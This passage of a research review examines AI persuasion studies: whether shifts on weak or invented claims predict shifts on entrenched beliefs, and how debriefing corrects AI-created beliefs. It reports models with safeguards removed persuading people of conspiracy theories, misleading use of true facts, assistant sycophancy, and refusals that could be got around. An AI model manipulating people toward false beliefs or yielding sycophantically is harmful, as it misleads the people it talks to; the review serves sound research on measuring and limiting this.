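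As with McGuire's truisms, an extreme rating doesn't necessarily mean a strong opinion. About 61 percent of participants started below 20 or above 80, so most already leaned one way or the other. To tell strong opinions from extreme ones, the researchers would have needed to ask participants how important the issue was to them or how certain they were.

The conversations also affected people's views on drug legalization in general, though less than their views on the measure. Strong opponents became 7.6 points more favourable to general legalization than the control group. But attitudes to legal cannabis didn't change reliably in any of the three groups. Cannabis was already legal in Massachusetts, so people there may have had more settled opinions about it. This is weak evidence that settled opinions resist persuasion, because the model was arguing about psychedelics, not cannabis.

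### How long the shifts lasted

More than a month after the American election conversations, Lin and colleagues surveyed 84 percent of the participants again. They estimated that 34 percent of each person's immediate change in candidate preference remained (interval 23 to 44 percent). If everyone who wasn't surveyed again had reverted to their original view, about a quarter of the change would have remained.

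*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites the remaining third as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were probably volatile. This evidence is weaker than the commentary suggests, because when the researchers directly compared people who had talked to the pro-Trump and pro-Harris models, the difference was about 26 percent of its original size and could have been due to chance.

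The researchers preferred their main method because it can detect smaller lasting effects in a small sample. It tests whether people who changed more right after the conversation were also further from their original view a month later. However, it relies on a correlation between changes in the same person, while the direct comparison relies on random assignment. The follow-up covered the presidential election, so it can't show whether people's new opinions about psychedelics lasted longer or faded sooner.

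### Core and peripheral issues

Velez and Liu, whose work on backfire effects appears above, also compared strong and weak opinions in their second experiment. GPT-3 wrote arguments about an issue that participants cared about deeply and about one that mattered less to them. Participants read arguments for their own position, arguments against it, or a mixture. The researchers encouraged some participants to be accurate and others to defend their side.

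On core issues, the type of argument made no reliable difference to how strongly people held their position. On peripheral issues, among people whom the researchers had encouraged to be accurate, those who read a mixture of supporting and opposing arguments held their position 0.38 points less strongly on a seven-point scale than those who read only supporting arguments. Those who read only opposing arguments held it 0.22 points less strongly than the supporting-only group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

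The instructions clearly affected certainty about peripheral issues, measured on a nine-point scale. Opposing arguments reduced certainty by 0.52 points compared with supporting ones among people encouraged to be accurate, but by only 0.02 points among those encouraged to defend their side. So even a weakly held opinion can be hard to change if people are trying to defend it.

People also treated opposing arguments differently when the issue mattered to them:

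| Reaction | Core issue | Peripheral issue |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in dismissive comments when arguments opposed the person's view | 12 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much stronger people rated supporting arguments than opposing ones, on a seven-point scale | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |

The difference in dismissive comments between core and peripheral issues was statistically significant. This fits active resistance, but prior information could also explain it, since people may know more objections to arguments about an issue they follow closely.

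This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of an issue's importance. Comparing core and peripheral issues also lets researchers choose a strong opinion for each person, instead of assuming that everyone cares about the same issue, such as abortion. In the first three experiments, just under half of the issues people named fell under five common subjects, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The rest were spread over dozens of other subjects.

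The comparison still has weaknesses. People who already strongly support a position have little room to become more supportive, which can shrink the difference between reading supporting and opposing arguments about a core issue. The arguments were also only a sentence long and came from GPT-3, a very old model. In a separate test, 200 raters judged GPT-3's arguments more persuasive than human-written ones from the debating site Kialo 45 percent of the time. Even if these arguments don't change people's opinions on core issues, a long conversation with a current model might.

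### Hundreds of issues and many studies

AI-written messages can also change opinions on polarized policies. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports significant attitude change in three experiments with 4,829 people, on policies that included an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Weakly held opinions are therefore not the only ones that move, but these experiments don't show how much smaller the shift is on a polarized policy.

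Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a much wider range of targets. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 British political issues, in conversations that lasted about nine minutes on average. With so many issues, the overall results depend much less on whether the researchers chose a few easy or difficult ones.

The experiments mainly compared models, training methods and instructions, so the average shift doesn't separate weak opinions from strong ones. They had an average of about 109 people per issue, split between models and conditions, which is too few to measure the shift on each issue precisely. Grouping the issues would work better. For example, a researcher could compare the 100 issues on which people were least certain beforehand with the 100 on which they were most certain.

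The most persuasive methods worked by getting models to use more information, but also made the models' claims less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that facts also mattered in persuading people about well-known politicians. When they told the models to avoid facts and evidence, the difference between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland.

If models persuade mainly by supplying information, they should usually have more influence on people who know little about a subject. That would help explain the large shifts on psychedelics without invoking party loyalty. But in two survey experiments with 19,145 people, instructing models to give more information made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less so.

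Combining existing studies hasn't yet settled how much the topic affects persuasion. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025) examines whether differences between models, conversation designs and subject areas explain the variation in results, but reports that some of its groups are too small to detect meaningful differences. For example, its comparison of models has five entries for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, four for versions of GPT-4 and three for Claude.

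Even with more studies, subject area would be a crude measure of opinion strength. "Politics" includes both an obscure zoning rule and abortion, and "health" includes both an invented supplement and childhood vaccination. Google DeepMind's comparison of policy, finance and health has the same limitation.

### Which comparisons are fair?

The next table lists the comparisons of weaker and stronger opinions. The figures use different scales and control groups, so they can only be compared within a row, and in the second row only with caution.

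| Comparison | Weaker opinions | Stronger opinions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues: low- and medium-strength topics against high-strength ones | Odds about 89% higher (rough estimate) | Odds 64.2% higher | Shows GPT-4's advantage over humans, not the size of the shift |
| Lin and colleagues: psychedelics against US candidates | 22.7 points | 2.9 points | Prior information, directness and starting positions also differ |
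| Lin and colleagues: moderate against extreme views on psychedelics | About 11.4 points in each direction | 14.8 points for opponents, 5.6 for supporters | Extreme ratings may not reflect strong opinions |
| Velez and Liu: peripheral against core issues, with encouragement to be accurate | 0.22 to 0.38 points out of 7 | No reliable shift | Less room for supporting arguments on core issues, and an old model |

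The comparison of moderate and extreme views on psychedelics is a fair test of whether a person's starting position predicts how far they will move, because everyone considered the same measure. Velez and Liu's comparison is a better test of whether importance matters. It suggests that people move less on issues they care about, but it can't give a good estimate of how much less they would move in response to a current model.

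The comparison between psychedelics and the presidential candidates shows the most striking gap, but it is the least suitable for measuring the effect of polarization. Its gap could arise because voters know less about the ballot measure or because their party hasn't told them what to think about it. The comparison can still help show which real votes a chatbot could influence most, whatever the reason for the gap. But the reason matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to use the measure as a stand-in for the presidential race.

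## Whether a shift on a weak claim predicts a shift on an entrenched one

Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion on dimmer street lamps by 12 points, and its developer wants to know what it could do to people's views on vaccines. An inference from the lamps to the vaccines rests on three premises:

1. The shift on the lamps is a real change of belief, not only a change in the answers people give.
2. The process that changed people's minds about the lamps would also change their minds about vaccines.
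3. The ratio between the two shifts is stable, so a researcher who has measured it once can use it again. A weaker version says only that persuaders keep the same order, so whichever chatbot does best on lamps also does best on vaccines.

How many of these premises the developer needs depends on what the result is for.

| Use | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | "It will shift views on vaccines by at most 12 points." | Weakly held claims always move at least as far as entrenched ones |
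| Ranking | "Model A would also beat model B on vaccines." | Persuaders keep the same order |
| Estimate of real influence | "It will shift views on vaccines by about 3 points." | Real change, the same process and a stable ratio |

An upper limit can still hold when some answers are false. If politeness adds 3 points to the shift on the lamps, the limit is just higher than it needs to be. A ranking of models also holds, provided that people are about equally polite to every model, but an estimate would be inaccurate.

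### Real change or polite answers?

Part of any shift could be a demand effect, but an answer given only out of politeness shouldn't last. In the British experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they talked to GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. That part was probably a real change, while the rest could have been politeness or a real change that wore off.

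The ratio also depends on how quickly each shift fades. If the shift on the lamps fell from 12 points to 4 within a month while a 3-point shift on vaccines held, the ratio would drop from 4 to 1.3. This is plausible, since weak attitudes are by definition less stable. Costello and colleagues also found that conspiracy believers had kept nearly all of their change after two months, while people in the political experiments lost more than half of theirs. But conspiracy theories differ from British policy issues in many ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

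### Does the same process move both?

The best evidence that weak and entrenched claims shift through the same process is that information seems to persuade people about both. In one condition of their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues let the model provide only relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructing it to persuade. Belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the model was instructed to persuade. Models that supplied more information were also generally more persuasive on British policy issues, in which most people were less invested.

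The elaboration likelihood model suggests that a shift on a weak claim may not predict a shift on an entrenched one. Two AI models could each shift belief in a claim about street lamps by 12 points, one by sounding expert and the other by arguing well, but only the second would have much success on vaccines.

Party loyalty might be another obstacle that exists only for some claims. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* reports two large experiments on party cues, in which information about a policy weakened the influence of a party's position on people's opinions, but effortful thinking by itself did not. Loyalty therefore seems to matter less when people know more about the policy. But following a party's lead on a policy is different from defending a view for twenty years, and these experiments don't show that information can change a view defended for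 that long.

If weak and entrenched claims differed only in how much people already knew, experts should be harder to persuade. With Jones and colleagues' puzzles, expertise in physics, logic or probability did not predict greater resistance to the AI, but people who enjoy effortful thinking did resist more, by about 4 percentage points per standard deviation. This is some evidence against the updating model, but it isn't decisive, because a physicist who has never seen the puzzle about the rock and the canoe may be as unsure of the answer as anyone else.

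### A better persuader changes the ratio

Even if the process is the same for both kinds of claim, the ratio between the shifts needn't be stable. In the earlier example of the updating model, an unsure person and a confident person both started at 50 and heard a message at 80, to which both assigned a standard deviation of 25. Now suppose a stronger persuader gives the same message so convincingly that both people assign it a standard deviation of 12.5.

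Halving the message's standard deviation to 12.5 makes the message four times as precise (1/12.5² = 0.0064, instead of 0.0016). The unsure person gives it a weight of 0.0064/(0.0025 + 0.0064) = 0.72, and the confident person gives it a weight of 0.0064/(0.0156 + 0.0064) = 0.29. Multiplying these weights by the distance of 30 points gives shifts of about 22 and 9 points.

| | Weaker persuader | Stronger persuader | Difference | Stronger divided by weaker |
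|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure person | 11.7 | 21.6 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Confident person | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Unsure divided by confident | 4.2 | 2.5 | | |

If a researcher measured the ratio of 4.2 with the weaker persuader and then saw the stronger one shift the unsure person by 21.6 points, they would predict a shift of 21.6/4.2 = 5.1 points for the confident person, but the true shift is 8.7 points.

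For people who start at the same distance from the message, the ratio is

(confident person's prior precision + message precision) / (unsure person's prior precision + message precision)

When hardly anyone trusts the message, the ratio of the shift on the weak claim to the shift on the entrenched one is close to 0.0156/0.0025, or 6.25. The ratio falls towards 1 as the message becomes more convincing, because a message that everyone trusts completely brings everyone to the same belief. So there is no fixed conversion factor, and one measured on last year's models will tend to underestimate how far this year's can shift entrenched beliefs.

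Testing on weakly held claims also understates the ratio between the two persuaders' effects. The stronger persuader shifts the unsure person 1.8 times as far as the weaker one does, and the confident person 3.1 times as far. The difference in points, however, is larger for the unsure person (9.9) than for the confident one (5.9). A developer who reports that a new model is "80 percent more persuasive" on trivial claims could therefore be describing a model that is three times as persuasive on serious ones.

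The persuaders rank in the same order on both claims in this example, so the weak claim predicts their ranking but not the size of the shift on the entrenched one. However, the example assumes that each persuader is equally convincing on every subject. A real model may be more convincing about vaccines than about lamps because it has more information about vaccines.

### Experiments in which AI models were persuaded

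Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, compared persuaders of different strength on neutral and held positions. The targets were 13 AI assistants rather than people. Three of these models also played the users, who argued one side of a topic in Brazilian Portuguese for five turns. A judge model then decided which side the assistant's last reply took.

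The researchers first found topics on which an assistant stayed neutral when a user explored both sides with it. They then found topics on which it took a side in the same kind of conversation, and had the persuaders argue for the opposite side.

| Persuader | Won over a neutral assistant | Reversed a held position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 59.3% |
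| Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model | 77.3% | 58.6% |
| Gap between strongest and weakest | 6.3 points | 12.4 points |

The persuaders ranked in the same order on neutral and held positions, but the gap between them was about twice as wide on held positions. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that persuasion tests that use only neutral starting positions understate how much the persuader's strength matters.

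That conclusion agrees with the worked example if the gap between persuaders is measured as a ratio, but not if it is measured in points, because the example's gap in points is narrower for the confident person. One reason is that the researchers counted reversals. When every persuader succeeds about 80 percent of the time, the best one can't do much better than the rest. Odds allow for this limit. Opus's odds of success are 1.5 times Sabiazinho's on neutral positions and 1.7 times on held ones, so the difference between the two kinds of position is much smaller when measured this way.

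The widening of the gap could also be due to chance. There were 110 conversations per persuader on neutral positions and about 200 on held ones. If we treat each conversation as independent, the gap widened by 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 7. The widening also came mainly from a few assistants that were easy to persuade. For example, Opus reversed Mistral Large 3's position in 94 percent of conversations, and Haiku did so in 61 percent. Three assistants that were harder to persuade resisted all of the persuaders about equally.

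There are further reasons to doubt that the result carries over to people. An assistant "held" a position only in the sense that it had taken a side in one conversation. It had not defended the view for years and would not lose friends by giving it up. Assistants also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in an online forum who had said whether a reply changed their view, and found that the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A persuader that wins arguments with emotion could therefore rank lower with AI assistants than with people.

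### Do persuaders keep their order?

Rankings of models by persuasiveness can change a great deal from one task to another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares 15 models on nine automated persuasion tests, with tasks ranging from arguing for a subjective opinion to playing a con artist who asks for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight reliable tests, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

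These tests differ in much more than the strength of the opinion, so they can't show that moving from weak to entrenched claims changes the models' ranking. Tests of honest argument produced moderately similar rankings, most of which followed the models' general capability. Rankings from the manipulation tests didn't match these or each other. A ranking based on honest arguments about street lamps may therefore predict the ranking for honest arguments about immigration fairly well, but it may be a poor predictor for scams.

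Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused task as zero, and the more capable models often refused the manipulative tasks, which lowered the average agreement by about a quarter. The same could easily happen with proxy claims. A model that will argue for an invented supplement but not against a real vaccine would rank high on the supplement claim and at the bottom on the vaccine claim. That is useful to know about the model as released, but its vaccine ranking would change at once if someone got around the refusals.

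The ranking of persuaders also varies across experiments on people. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. About 76 percent of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. If AI's advantage over humans depends this much on the setting, one AI model's advantage over another probably does too.

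### Upper limits and committed believers

A shift on a weak claim may not even give an upper limit for the shift on an entrenched one, which is the prediction that assumes the least. People ought to give up a view on street lamps more readily than one they care about, but the conspiracy believers moved by 12 to 17 points, while Jones and colleagues put the usual range in AI persuasion studies at 5 to 15. On the Massachusetts psychedelics measure, strong opponents also moved further than people with moderate views. A limit taken from ordinary policy experiments would often have been too low.

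A defender of the limit could reply that a model has better arguments against a conspiracy theory than it could find about lamps, because the theory is usually false. This is probably right, and people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview did move less. If so, a low-stakes claim gives an upper limit only if the model has equally good material on both claims. Gemini had only a description of an invented supplement to work with, so a limit taken from that conversation could be far too low.

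The size of the shift also depends on how far the person starts from the message's position. Suppose the confident person starts at 10 rather than 50, and the message is at 90, which is 80 points away. The weaker persuader shifts this person by 0.093 × 80 = 7.4 points, which is still less than the 11.7 points for the unsure person who was 30 points away. The stronger persuader shifts the confident person by 0.29 × 80 = 23.2 points, and the unsure person by only 21.6. So with the same people and claims, the unsure person's shift is an upper limit on the confident person's for the weaker model, but not for its successor.

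Proxy claims would be more useful if participants started about as far from the message as committed believers do. Cats are a better subject than lamps for this because people's ratings are more extreme.

### From opinions to actions

To estimate real influence, researchers also need to measure what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk to 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. People who had discussed a petition were more likely to sign it than people who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 points in the other.

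The conversations changed whether people signed petitions as well as their survey answers, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second study. These correlations are imprecise (with only 15 combinations, the first could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5), but the result for one strategy also suggests that the two effects differ. Telling models to give information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

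Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who did. Proxy claims about an invented fund or dimmer street lamps have no long-standing supporters, so experiments on them can't measure how well a model gets committed people to act. A model could have no effect on entrenched opinions and still influence an election by getting the people who hold them to vote.

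### The precedent of inoculation

McGuire began his psychology research on inoculation against persuasion with truisms, such as the value of toothbrushing, because participants would have no defences of their own, so any resistance had to come from the experiment. AI researchers choose invented products for much the same reason.

It wasn't clear that inoculation would work on controversial subjects, where everyone has already heard some of the attacks. Later researchers tested it on such subjects, including political campaigns. In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests in a meta-analysis and found that inoculation generally made people more resistant to persuasion. They didn't find that resistance reliably increased with people's involvement in the issue.

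Inoculation research is encouraging for proxy claims, because a finding from uncontroversial subjects such as toothbrushing also held for controversial ones. But only the direction of the effect carried over. Researchers could not have predicted its size in an election campaign from the toothbrushing results, and had to run experiments on controversial topics to measure it. Inoculation also strengthens a view people already hold, which may generalize more easily than changing one.

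### Designs that would test transfer

Clifford and Rainey (2025), in *The Limits (and Strengths) of Single-Topic Experiments*, used realistic figures from a party-cue experiment they had run with Thomas Leeper to calculate how often a single-topic study would capture the typical effect across topics. With 1,000 participants and one topic chosen at random, a 95 percent confidence interval would contain that effect only 72 percent of the time, because the interval accounts for chance differences between participants but not for the choice of an unusual topic. If the researcher deliberately picks a topic with a large effect (one standard deviation above average), the figure falls to 67 percent, and nearly all of the intervals that miss are too high. Larger samples make the problem worse because they narrow the interval around the effect for the chosen topic, not the typical effect.

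Clifford and Rainey still see a use for such topics in early studies that aim to show, with few resources, that an effect exists. To generalize, they recommend topic sampling, in which researchers list the population of topics they care about, draw a random sample, run the same experiment on each and combine the results in a hierarchical model. The model estimates the typical effect and how much effects vary between topics. Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, suggest 25 to 50 topics and 20 to 50 percent more participants than a single-topic study would need.

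Topic sampling alone wouldn't separate weak opinions from strong ones, so each participant should also rate the importance and certainty of their view before the conversation, as *From SERPs to Sound* did with importance. The shift for person *i* on topic *j* could then be

shift = *a* + *b* × strength*ᵢⱼ* + *u*ⱼ

Here *a* is the expected shift for someone whose strength rating is zero, *b* is the change in the shift for each extra point of strength, and *u*ⱼ is the part of the shift specific to topic *j*. A negative *b* would mean people move less on views they hold strongly. The spread of *u*ⱼ matters as much as *b*, because it shows how far off a prediction for an untested topic is likely to be. If the spread were 10 points, a prediction of 3 points for vaccines would be nearly useless.

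Participants could also supply some of the topics. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 106 people discussed a proposition of their own choice and another 32 discussed a standard debate topic. Both groups shifted more than a control group, but conversations about people's own propositions lasted two to ten turns while the others always lasted four, which confounds the comparison. A better study would give everyone one conversation of each kind, of the same length and in random order.

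Testing whether persuaders rank the same on weak and entrenched claims takes many persuaders. With 15 models, Dementaviciute and colleagues put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so we would learn almost nothing from three or four models. The test also needs a fairly precise measurement of each shift. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, measuring a shift with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,600 people, half of them in a control group. Fifteen models on two kinds of claim would need 48,000 people, or a little over half that if the models shared control groups. That is expensive but possible, since the British experiments on 707 issues had almost 77,000 participants.

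Researchers will still leave the most harmful claims out of the list they sample from. For example, they can have a model argue for vaccines but not against them. They could partly fill this gap by using safe questions with right answers, like the quizzes that Liu and colleagues ran, to measure how much less persuasive a model is when it argues for the wrong side. They would measure this separately for people who are sure of their answers and people who aren't. They could then apply that difference to the shift they get from truthful arguments about vaccines to estimate the shift from false ones. The estimate would still be an extrapolation, but it would be based on people who have strong views on vaccines rather than people who have no views on street lamps.

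## Whether weak and invented claims prevent lasting harm

Leaving the most harmful claims out of an experiment protects participants only if the remaining claims are harmless. Researchers who use weakly held or invented claims have three reasons to think they are, each with some support but none reliable enough to take for granted. The reasons are that an attitude formed in ten minutes should fade, that nobody can act on a belief about a product that doesn't exist, and that debriefing should remove whatever is left.

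### Do new attitudes fade?

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes people adopt without much thought fade faster than those they reach by reasoning. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel tested a version of this by combining 54 datasets in which people gave their attitude right after a message and again later, on average about two weeks later. They separated issues on which people probably already had an attitude, such as abortion, from new ones, such as a fictitious product. The table shows how much more persuasive a message was from a credible source than from a non-credible one, in standard deviations.

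| Earlier attitude? | Knowledge of the issue | Right after the message | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low or moderate | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No | High | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Yes | Low or moderate | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Yes | High | 0.24 | 0.16 |

On new issues that people knew little about, the advantage of a credible source fell by more than half over time, as the model predicts. But it started so high that the remaining advantage (0.35) was about as large as the immediate effect on people with an earlier attitude and limited knowledge (0.33).

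The arguments themselves lost hardly any of their effect. In 16 data sets, agreement fell by 0.07 standard deviations between ratings among people who read a message with no named source, whether or not they had an earlier attitude. Chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying information, so the attitudes they create may be closer to those formed from these messages. However, in more than a quarter of all the data sets, both ratings were taken on the same day, which could make attitudes look more durable than they are.

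Conspiracy believers in Costello and colleagues' 2024 AI experiments kept nearly all of their change in belief, while participants in the political AI experiments lost most of their attitude change within a month. None of these experiments used an invented claim, so they don't show how quickly attitudes to a fictitious product fade.

A person who had no view to begin with also has no earlier position to return to when the persuasion fades. Someone who has opposed gun control for years can drift back to that view because they remember their old arguments and have friends who repeat them. But a person who first heard of a supplement from a chatbot has only the chatbot's account of it. They may forget the product entirely, or forget the details and keep a vague impression that slow-acting tablets are better. The people they know won't contradict that impression because they haven't heard of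 the product.

### What people take away from an invented product

Nobody can buy a supplement that doesn't exist, so a false belief about it can't directly harm anyone's finances or health. But a belief about an invented thing often includes a belief about real things. A participant who comes to prefer an invented fund that buys robotics and space companies could easily find a real fund that does the same.

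People have drawn this kind of general lesson from fictitious material. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that taking risks made someone a better firefighter or that it made them a worse one. The researchers then revealed that they had made the cases up, but people's beliefs about real firefighters still leaned in the direction of the cases they had read.

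People can keep a belief after the information behind it is retracted, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, trace it largely to the explanations people come up with. Someone who reads about a successful, daring firefighter may reason that a fire leaves no time for hesitation. That reasoning doesn't depend on the firefighter being real, so it persists after the reader learns that he isn't. Earlier researchers found more perseverance when they asked people to write such explanations down, and less when they asked people to explain why the opposite might be true.

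A chatbot that promotes an invented supplement gives people many explanations of this kind. If it persuades a poor sleeper that a fast-acting tablet is worth a groggy morning, its reasons apply equally to real tablets sold in pharmacies. The features that make an invented product realistic enough to be a good proxy also make beliefs about it more likely to carry over to real products. Researchers could check for this by asking participants after the debriefing what they think of a real product of the same type, and comparing their answers with a control group's.

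### What debriefing removes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, found that exposing a deception doesn't necessarily end its effects. They gave 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, an unfamiliar task and false feedback about how well they had done. Afterwards they explained that they had fixed the feedback in advance. The participants, and others who had watched, still tended to judge the participants' ability by the false feedback. Ross and colleagues report that a longer debriefing, which also explained how impressions can outlast the evidence behind them, generally corrected participants' views of themselves. The task was new and had no importance outside the laboratory, which suggests that novelty doesn't necessarily make a belief easy to remove.

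A correction can also look more complete than it is. In four experiments reported in *Easier Done Than Undone* (Gregg, Seibt and Banaji, 2006), people came to prefer one imagined social group to another. These preferences formed easily, both in what people reported and in their automatic reactions, which psychologists usually infer from response times. When the researchers tried to reverse the preferences, people readily changed what they reported, but their automatic reactions mostly stayed the same, so the usual rating scale would have shown a successful correction. Psychologists disagree about how far automatic reactions influence behaviour, so it is less clear how much this matters.

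Misinformation can keep influencing people's reasoning after it is corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, people read several reports about an event, learn that one was wrong, and still rely on it when they explain what happened. Lewandowsky and colleagues write in *The Debunking Handbook 2020* that fact-checks reduce false beliefs but that this influence often remains. Detailed corrections work better than bare ones. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote a meta-analysis of the subject, calls a simple statement that something is false "largely ineffective".

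Corrections usually work best when they replace the false claim with a true one. That is harder with an invented supplement, because there are no true facts about it. Researchers can tell participants that the supplement doesn't exist, and nobody has much reason to dispute that. But to correct any general lesson participants have drawn, researchers would need to add facts about real supplements.

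The best evidence that low-stakes claims are easier to correct comes from Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*. In one experiment, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people shown misinformation about Covid vaccines than among those shown something harmless. It was still 8.4 points higher among people who saw the misinformation and then received a standard debriefing before answering. Standard debriefing worked more consistently on non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

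Clayton and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of people's earlier beliefs. This is plausible, but two other factors could also contribute. The myths have clear factual answers, unlike the question of whether to dim the street lamps, and the participants came from a different recruitment platform.

Clayton and colleagues then tested a better debriefing, which gave people a full fact-check immediately after the study's questions and required them to affirm that they had seen false information. In two experiments with 4,772 people in total, it made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard version had no discernible effect. But people who have just affirmed that a claim has no evidence behind it may feel obliged to answer consistently. Clayton and colleagues say future research should examine whether the change is sincere and lasting.

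A vague debriefing can do slight harm. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports an experiment with 896 Americans in which only a debriefing with fact-checks and links to sources reduced belief in false news. The standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in true news.

### Does the correction last?

A few researchers have contacted people again after a debriefing, with encouraging results. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, questioned 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news about Covid and debriefing them in detail. False beliefs and false memories had declined, and the small effects on planned health behaviour had disappeared. People were also less likely to believe fake stories they hadn't seen before. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers gave people false memories and then debriefed them. Three days later,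 very few still had the false memories. However, 22 of the 123 participants didn't answer the follow-up, and they may have included the people who most resented the deception.

A week may be too short to reveal a possible sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time. Hovland and his colleagues first noticed the effect in wartime research, when soldiers who had watched an army film differed more from those who hadn't after nine weeks than after five days. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets in which people received a reason to discount a message, such as an unreliable source or a statement that the message was false. One explanation for the effect is that people forget the reason to discount a message sooner than they forget its arguments.

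The conditions that strengthened the sleeper effect resemble those of a good AI persuasion experiment. People's agreement increased more over time when both the message and the reason to discount it had a strong initial effect, when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason came after the message, as a debriefing always does. A debriefing that answers each argument is probably safer than one that only discredits the chatbot, because participants who forget where they heard an argument may still remember what was wrong with it.

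### Correcting beliefs that an AI model created

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction after AI persuasion. In four studies, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about (rated between 25 and 75 out of 100) with a model that argued either for or against it. The studies deliberately chose weakly held opinions, but the claims were hardly safe, since automated fact-checking classified 91 percent of them as false.

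The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. People who had heard the case for the theory read that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted each false claim in it. In the first study, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points. The table shows how far people's final belief was from its starting level.

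| | Without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing the case for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After hearing only the case against it | −12.1 | −12.9 |

Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the misleading conversation, and belief in the theory did end up below its starting level. But the correction was itself a conversation in which a model gave people evidence against the theory, and people who heard only such evidence ended up about 12 or 13 points below their starting level. People who had first been misled ended up 6 to 10 points higher than that, so some of the misleading conversation's effect may have survived. Alternatively, the second model may have lowered belief less because it had to rebut particular statements, not the whole theory.

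All three ratings came from a single session, so the study can't show whether the correction lasted. Participants also gave their final rating just after learning that the AI might have misled them, and some may have wanted to distance themselves from what it had said.

In the fourth study, three newer models raised belief more than earlier models had: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Corrections again reversed the increases. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when instructed to argue for it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

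Researchers can also limit the harm beforehand. In the third study, telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to about 4.6 points and left the case against the theory about as persuasive as before. The remaining increase came largely from true facts that the model selected or presented misleadingly. Listing false statements in a debriefing would not correct these, so the debriefing should also supply the missing context.

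Arguing for one theory also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, belief in unrelated theories fell after a model argued against one theory. Costello and colleagues measured general conspiracy belief before and after the persuasive conversation, but not after the correction, so researchers can't assume that correcting the original claim also reverses the rise in belief in other theories.

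However, the misleading conversations had little effect on what people said they would post. In the fourth study, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. If real posts follow the same pattern, participants are less likely to spread such beliefs than to hold them.

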